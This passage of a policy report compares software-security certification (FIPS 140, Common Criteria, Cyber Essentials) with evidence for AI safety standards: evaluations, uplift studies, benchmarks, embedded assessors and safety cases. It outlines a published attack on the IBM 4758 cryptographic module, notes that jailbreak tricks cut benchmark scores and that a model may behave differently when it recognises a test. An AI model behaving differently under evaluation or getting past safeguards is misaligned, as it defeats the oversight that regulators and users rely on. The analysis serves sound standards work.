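| Presumption of conformity | Cyber Resilience Act: first standard published, main duties from December 2027 | AI Act: one standard cited for high-risk systems, none for general-purpose models | Only for general-purpose models |
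| Deception | The FTC can act on false security claims | The FTC can act on false AI claims | No |
| Negligence | Courts can refer to settled practice | Little settled practice | Probably |

The claim holds best for private contracts and public purchasing. In both, software security has a powerful buyer or gatekeeper, a detailed standard and people who can check compliance. AI safety has large customers but no model-safety standard that they all demand. This could change fairly quickly, since the US government could write such a standard into its contracts as soon as one existed, but CMMC suggests the process may take longer.

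For high-risk systems in Europe, the claim is wrong or at least premature. The AI Act has a standard with legal effect, while the Cyber Resilience Act's first standard has only just appeared. The main duties under both laws begin to apply in December 2027. The AI standards took longer to write, 38 months from request to first publication compared with 21, and the EU moved its deadline because of the delay. But there is no evidence yet in either field that authorities will enforce these duties.

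The Commission can already demand information from the developer of a frontier model, inspect the model and impose a fine larger than the maximum under the Cyber Resilience Act. But there is no harmonised standard for what will satisfy the Commission. Each developer therefore risks a large fine and also has to pay to work out for itself how to avoid one. A common standard should let developers share that expense.

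Outside Europe and a few American states, laws and standards have little force. Britain relies on its existing regulators and Singapore favours voluntary testing, according to CEPA. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them better prepared in their institutions than in verification, compliance and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Many governments could therefore require developers to meet a standard before having anyone able to check compliance.

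## What evidence can show that a standard has been met

Anyone checking compliance with a standard can look for three kinds of evidence. Process evidence shows that a firm followed a procedure, such as having a second engineer review every design. Control evidence shows that a safeguard exists and works when someone tries to get past it. Outcome evidence shows that harm has become less likely. Process evidence is usually the cheapest for auditors to collect, but the people who rely on a product care mostly about the outcome.

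Evidence of a good process doesn't guarantee that the controls are in place. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), includes answers from 53 organisations with a certificate for ISO 27001, the management-system standard for information security. None had a certificate from Cyber Essentials, a government scheme that covers five basic controls, such as firewalls and prompt software updates, and 42% said they met only some of those controls. The sample is small, but a customer who saw only the ISO certificates couldn't have told which organisations lacked some of the controls.

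The table takes one claim from software security and one from AI safety through all three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | "This cryptographic module is correctly built" | "This model will not help a novice make a weapon" |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Engineers reviewed the design and controlled changes to it | The developer ran the evaluations its policy requires before release |
| Control | The module encrypts correctly and erases its keys if someone opens it | The model refuses dangerous requests, and filters catch what it lets through |
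| Outcome | Thieves steal fewer keys from banks that use such modules | Novices with the model get no closer to a weapon than novices without it |

### What a laboratory can show about a cryptographic module

A cryptographic module is hardware or software that stores secret keys and uses them to encrypt or sign data. Banks use them to protect customers' PINs. Published standards already define much of what it means to build a module correctly. For a given key and message, an encryption standard allows exactly one output, so a laboratory can feed the module test messages and compare the results with the correct outputs. The laboratory can also drill into the case to see whether the module erases its keys.

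IBM's 4758 cryptographic module passed at the highest of the four levels in FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such modules. It had layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) explain in *How Certification Systems Fail* how an attacker could extract a bank's keys without touching any of these protections.

The module used triple DES, which encrypts a message with the left half of a key, decrypts the result with the right half, and encrypts it again with the left half. Each half is 56 bits long. If the halves are the same, the first two steps cancel out and leave ordinary single DES, which kept the module compatible with older equipment. A computer can find a 56-bit key by trying all 2⁵⁶ possibilities, about 72 quadrillion, but it can't do this for a 112-bit key. IBM's software therefore refused to export a 112-bit key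 under the protection of a 56-bit one. The attack got around this rule in three steps:

1. The attacker asks the module to make two 56-bit keys and finds both by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001.
2. The attacker joins them as the left and right halves of a new 112-bit key. The software allows this because it doesn't bind the two halves of a key together.
3. The attacker asks the module to export the bank's keys encrypted under the new key, and decrypts them.

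Guessing the two 56-bit halves of a 112-bit key separately takes at most 2 × 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ guesses, compared with up to 2¹¹² for guessing the whole key at once. The laboratory had examined the hardware and core software, but the flaw was in the banking software that ran on top. Its evidence about controls could therefore be entirely sound and still not show much about whether a bank's keys were safe.

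Certified products have also had more basic flaws. In 2017 researchers found that some Infineon security chips generated keys so predictably that an attacker could work out the secret key from the public one. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) lists this flaw, known as ROCA, among several that exposed private keys in products certified at high assurance levels.

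### Sixty years of security certification

Software security is therefore a less encouraging precedent for AI than it first appears. Baker, in *Cybersecurity Standards and Testing*, traces the problem to the 1960s, when people could first share a computer at the same time and defence customers worried about who might see classified data. Many experts thought the solution was to set standards and test systems against them. Baker says this approach has come closest to solving the problem so far, but calls it "at best a partial success".

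The first serious testing scheme was the US Defense Department's Orange Book. The National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated products against it from 1985 to 2000 at taxpayers' expense. An evaluation could take two or three years, so approved products were always obsolete and few people bought them, according to *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of Anderson's security engineering textbook (2020). Lipner (2015) writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the government and vendors both invested heavily in the scheme and then largely abandoned it.

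In the 1990s the United States and its allies agreed to replace their national schemes with a single standard, the Common Criteria. Participating countries are supposed to recognise each other's evaluations, so a vendor can pay for one and use it in many markets. The vendor usually picks a protection profile, which lists the security requirements for a type of product such as a smart card or firewall. A laboratory then examines the product at one of seven assurance levels. Level 1 needs only functional testing, while level 7 also requires a mathematically verified design. Janovsky and colleagues say the scheme focuses mainly on the development process, on the assumption that a correct process will probably produce a secure product.

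An evaluation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take months or years. Anderson puts the cost at several million euros for a start-up that wants to sell cryptographic modules, and says the scheme now shields established firms from competition. Vendors also influence what an evaluation covers. They may write a protection profile around what they already do well, or have the boot code evaluated but leave out most of the operating system.

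Vendors choose and pay the laboratories, just as AI developers choose and pay their certifiers. A government body reviews the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. It can also revoke a poor laboratory's licence, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where it had. Laboratories with high standards complained to the researchers about losing business. Strictness also varies between countries. Anderson describes German evaluations as almost impossibly difficult and Spanish and Hungarian ones as easy, with a German evaluation costing perhaps three times as much as a Hungarian one. If every country accepts every certificate, few vendors will pay the German price. Britain withdrew from the scheme in 2019.

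British banks used a looser version of Common Criteria evaluation for the terminals on which shoppers enter their PINs. A licensed laboratory evaluated the terminals, but the government body that should have reviewed the laboratory's work never took part. Vendors still advertised the terminals as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. On one model, a criminal could record PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a communication line inside.

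Updates cause another problem. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) reports that certificates are usually valid for five years. A product that gets a security patch every month would go through about 60 versions in that time. The scheme has a shorter procedure for small changes, but a customer may still have to choose between the version that the laboratory examined and a newer one with fewer known flaws.

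Software security has one clear advantage because researchers and vendors report flaws to public registries, where they can be counted. NIST's National Vulnerability Database lists the products and versions that each flaw affects. Janovsky and colleagues used it to find flaws reported in certified products. They collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates and wrote software that matched the products' names and versions with those in the database. When experts checked a sample, nearly 90% of the matches were correct. The team could then identify which security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe flaws.

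Such correlations need careful interpretation because researchers examine popular products more closely. A product with no recorded flaws may be secure, or it may have received little scrutiny. Even this imperfect check is difficult in AI safety, which has no comparably established registry linking each failure to particular models and versions.

### Cyber Essentials and the insurance figures

Cyber Essentials is much cheaper than the Common Criteria, and Britain has tried to measure what it achieves. The scheme is meant to stop common attacks by people with limited skill. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes a self-assessment, which a certification body verifies. Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same five controls but adds independent testing. Certificates last a year.

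The controls themselves seem to work. DSIT cites a 2015 study in which the controls mitigated 99% of internet-originating vulnerabilities, while none were mitigated without them. This is evidence about the controls, and it can't show whether certified organisations keep them working all year or suffer fewer attacks.

Between October and December 2023, DSIT's evaluation surveyed 606 users of the scheme (current or former certificate holders) and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. The scheme's operator sent the survey link to users, so those who liked the scheme may have been more willing to answer. Of the users, 82% were confident that the controls protected them. But organisations without certificates were about as confident in their own security, and DSIT suspected that both groups were overconfident. Users also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls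 in place without the scheme, and if so, certification changed less than it seems.

The survey couldn't directly measure the scheme's effect on attacks, because successful attacks are infrequent and victims may not report them. Among users, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they began using it to manage their suppliers' risks, and 57% found it too hard to tell.

Insurance claims are closer to evidence of outcomes. DSIT reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government minister gave a figure of 92% and said the government could "now prove" the scheme worked.

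A lower claim rate among certified organisations doesn't prove that certification prevents claims, because organisations choose whether to apply. Suppose that careful organisations have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless ones have a 10% chance, and certification has no effect. If 95% of certified organisations are careful, their claim rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. If only 30% of uncertified organisations are careful, their rate is 0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 10% = 7.3%. The rate for certified organisations is 80% lower only because more of them are careful.

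Certified organisations are unusual. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, fewer than 1% of eligible organisations (just over 31,000 of more than 5 million) had a certificate in February 2024. DSIT's data show that the scheme had certified about 31% of large private businesses but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. The true effect of certification on claims is probably between nothing and 80%, since the controls block common attacks. The government could narrow that range by offering free certification to a random half of the organisations that want it and comparing the two halves' claims a few years later.

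### Why the claim about weapons is harder to prove

A developer can produce process evidence for an AI model fairly easily, such as a record of which evaluations were run and who approved the release. Control evidence is harder to produce because no document specifies everything the model should do. Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* attributes much of the difficulty to the wide range of inputs, outputs and uses of generative AI. A tester can list dangerous questions but not every way to ask them. The right answer may also depend on who is asking, since an explanation of how to grow bacteria could help a student do homework or a novice make a weapon.

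Results also depend on how hard the testers try. If a model gives dangerous help on 2% of attempts, a tester who asks once will probably see a refusal, but one who asks 100 times has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of getting the help at least once. Better wording, more computing time or a trick to get around the safeguards could raise the chance further. For a developer that wants to show its model is harmless, a tester who makes little effort is both cheaper and more likely to give the desired result. Laboratories that test encryption can also make too little effort, but whether an output is correct doesn't depend on how hard they try.

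The model may also change after the test. A developer can retrain it, change its hidden instructions or adjust a filter, any of which can affect its answers to questions that have nothing to do with the change. With ordinary software, engineers can often see which parts of the code have changed and retest those. Even the same AI model may behave differently depending on who runs it, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance from the international evaluation network NAAIMES. Companies that host a model may compress it to save money, limit how much text it can handle, or configure it wrongly. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

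Rare failures are the hardest to find. If a model gives no dangerous answers in *n* independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For 12,000 tests, that limit is 1 in 4,000. If people made a million similar requests a year, a failure rate just under the limit would still produce almost 250 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble those asked by users seeking dangerous answers, and those users will look for questions the testers missed.

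The closest thing to outcome evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare novices who have the model with novices who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. If each group has 50 people and nobody finishes the task, the true success rate in either group could still be as high as 6%, so the study couldn't rule out a substantial effect. Somebody also has to judge whether success at the simulated steps predicts success at making a weapon. Real attacks are so rare that several years without one would be little evidence that a safety standard had helped.

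### Shared tests and shared guidance

Developers can still share tests for narrower questions. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024 and described the method in a 2025 paper. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons that kill indiscriminately. MLCommons wrote 24,000 prompts, published half for practice and kept the other half secret for official tests. It uses a group of AI models to check whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules.

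The system under test receives one of five grades. The top grade requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of answers, and no system achieved it in the first round. The other grades compare a system with a reference built from smaller, openly available models. A "Good" system, for example, has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference. If the reference has violations in 2% of its answers, systems with rates of 1% and 3% could both be graded "Good".

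AILuminate pools much of the cost of designing a test and gives customers results they can compare. Its main test uses single prompts, mostly of the kind an ordinary user might write, whereas a determined novice would keep trying. When MLCommons added common tricks for getting around safeguards, in a draft benchmark released in October 2025, text models' safety scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average. A good AILuminate grade is therefore useful control evidence about everyday use, but weak evidence for the claim about weapons.

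NAAIMES advised evaluators on how to run existing tests. Its guidance recommends applying the same scoring rules to every model but allows the prompts to differ, because wording that suits one model may hide what another can do. It also suggests dividing the test questions into three sets. Evaluators use two to five questions to explore the model, typically 70–80% to find the best prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. Without this split, they might tune their prompts to the same questions they use for the reported score.

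The guidance also covers the quality of the evidence. Evaluators should repeat each question, report how uncertain the result is, and keep full logs with the model version, provider and settings. If an AI model grades the answers, evaluators should check a sample of its grades against human judgement. They should also look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online. An evaluator who follows this advice can give others enough detail to reproduce a result or find a mistake in it.

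However, NAAIMES limited the document to automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Two laboratories could follow it carefully, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release. The guidance also does not specify what an evaluator with little money should do first, so one evaluator might run a cheap evaluation and another an expensive one, and both might claim to have followed it.

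### An audit of three AI frameworks

Evidence that a developer has met a standard is less useful if the standard has gaps. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examined NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a British toolkit on AI and data protection, and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read each document line by line and noted every passage that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They dropped the points they couldn't agree on, and four industry experts checked the rest, which left 136 concerns.

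The researchers scored each concern by multiplying its probability, from 1 to 5, by its severity, from 1 to 4. They concluded that NIST's framework did not address 69% of the risks they had identified, and that the British toolkit did not resolve 80% of its high-risk concerns. Vague instructions and missing details were common causes.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Under the scoring method, a negligible problem that happens constantly gets 5 × 1 = 5 points, while a catastrophic one that nobody expects gets 1 × 4 = 4. That may be reasonable for ranking everyday security problems, but it would be a poor way to rank help with weapons. The researchers agreed closely with each other, scoring 0.84 to 0.90 where 1 is perfect agreement, but they could have made the same mistakes. They also judged what the documents say and didn't measure how often organisations that follow the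 documents suffer attacks.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the British toolkit and ALTAI were never meant to be security standards. The audit acknowledges this but warns that organisations use them as if they were. Standards outside AI have the same problem. An earlier audit with a similar method found 148 issues in three digital compliance standards.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

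An outsider who sees only a finished report can't tell how hard a developer tried to find problems. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

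OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Embedded assessors can improve process evidence more than other kinds of evidence. They can see whether staff ran a test properly, what happened to a worrying result, and whether the company released the same model it tested. If they may also probe the safeguards, they can collect better control evidence. Their access should make proxy compliance harder, but it won't reveal a failure that occurs once in a million uses, and they have to rely on the same imperfect tests as everyone else.

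Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, these assessors are there because the companies invited them. A company that dislikes their findings could choose not to renew the arrangement. The right to publish is an important safeguard, because readers would notice if the reports stopped. METR works with both companies and may be able to apply general lessons from one to the other, but each developer needs people who know its own systems. Smaller developers could hardly afford to host a similar team, and there may not be enough qualified assessors to staff one.

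### Safety cases

Checklists work well when engineers know in advance what a safe product looks like. When they don't, a developer can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It begins with a main claim, divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Reviewers then look for the weakest step. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the 1990s. The rule followed a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it would review a safety case before releasing a model that reaches one of its capability thresholds.

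For the claim about weapons, a developer might offer three arguments:

1. Novices with the model get no further than novices without it.
2. If the model could help them, its safeguards would stop it from doing so.
3. If someone got past the safeguards, the developer would notice and cut off their access in time.

The main claim holds if any of these three arguments is true. If each has a 10% chance of being false and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are false is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But if there is also a 2% chance that a single mistake, such as a poor understanding of how novices learn laboratory skills, undermines all three, the total risk rises to about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. Reviewers may therefore find it most useful to ask what the arguments have in common.

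A safety case can also show which changes would invalidate it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, for example, the second and third arguments fail because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't revoke anyone's access. A checklist that covers only whether safeguards exist might not reveal this problem.

Safety cases have failed before. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A developer that writes a safety case for its own model has at least as strong a reason to conclude that the model is safe, so the case needs a reviewer who is free to reject it.

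Safety cases are harder to share than checklists. Developers can pool the cost of a template, a list of ways novices might misuse a model, and research on how well common safeguards work, but each developer must still supply evidence about its own model. An expert also has to read the whole argument. A purchasing department that can look up a certificate in minutes probably can't judge a 200-page safety case.

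### Why weak evidence leads to repeated tests

Relying on somebody else's test saves customers and regulators money only if they trust it. Cyber Essentials gives a rough idea of how much the strength of the evidence matters. In DSIT's survey, 48% of users said they saved time checking a supplier that had the basic certificate, and 59% said so for Cyber Essentials Plus, which includes independent testing. 76% of users also said that having a certificate reduced the checks their own customers made on them. DSIT concluded that the scheme made checks easier for some organisations, but not in every case.

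Even governments that are friendly with each other want to run their own tests of frontier AI. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (May 2026) announced separate agreements that involve testing its frontier models, one with the American government institute and one with the British. The two institutes have worked together, but they can't count on sharing access. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their reviews. The British institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

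Repeating a test can cost more than firms save by designing it together. In the earlier example, five firms saved $31 million by sharing the design of a test, then spent $40 million a year running it on their 20 models. If the American and British governments each repeat every test at the same price, the yearly total rises to $120 million. The extra $80 million is more than twice what the firms saved on design.

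Some repeated testing is worth paying for. If two teams each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 4%. Most of that benefit disappears if both teams use the same questions and settings. A second government would learn more by checking the first government's logs, repeating a small sample of its tests, and spending the rest of its budget on different ones.

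Reusing test results requires governments and evaluators to share more than a final score. In late 2024, NAAIMES, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, made an early attempt at joint testing on Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B. The exercise explored differences in method and wasn't meant to produce new safety findings. Advice on logs and settings from the follow-up exercise should make results easier to reuse, at least for models that every member can obtain.

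Customers also need a way to judge the evaluator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for companies that test AI, and that UKAS certify the companies that meet them. But even a competent tester can't supply evidence that current methods can't produce. A bank buying a customer-service chatbot may reasonably accept one good test of how often it gives false answers, but a government worried about biological weapons will probably keep doing its own tests.
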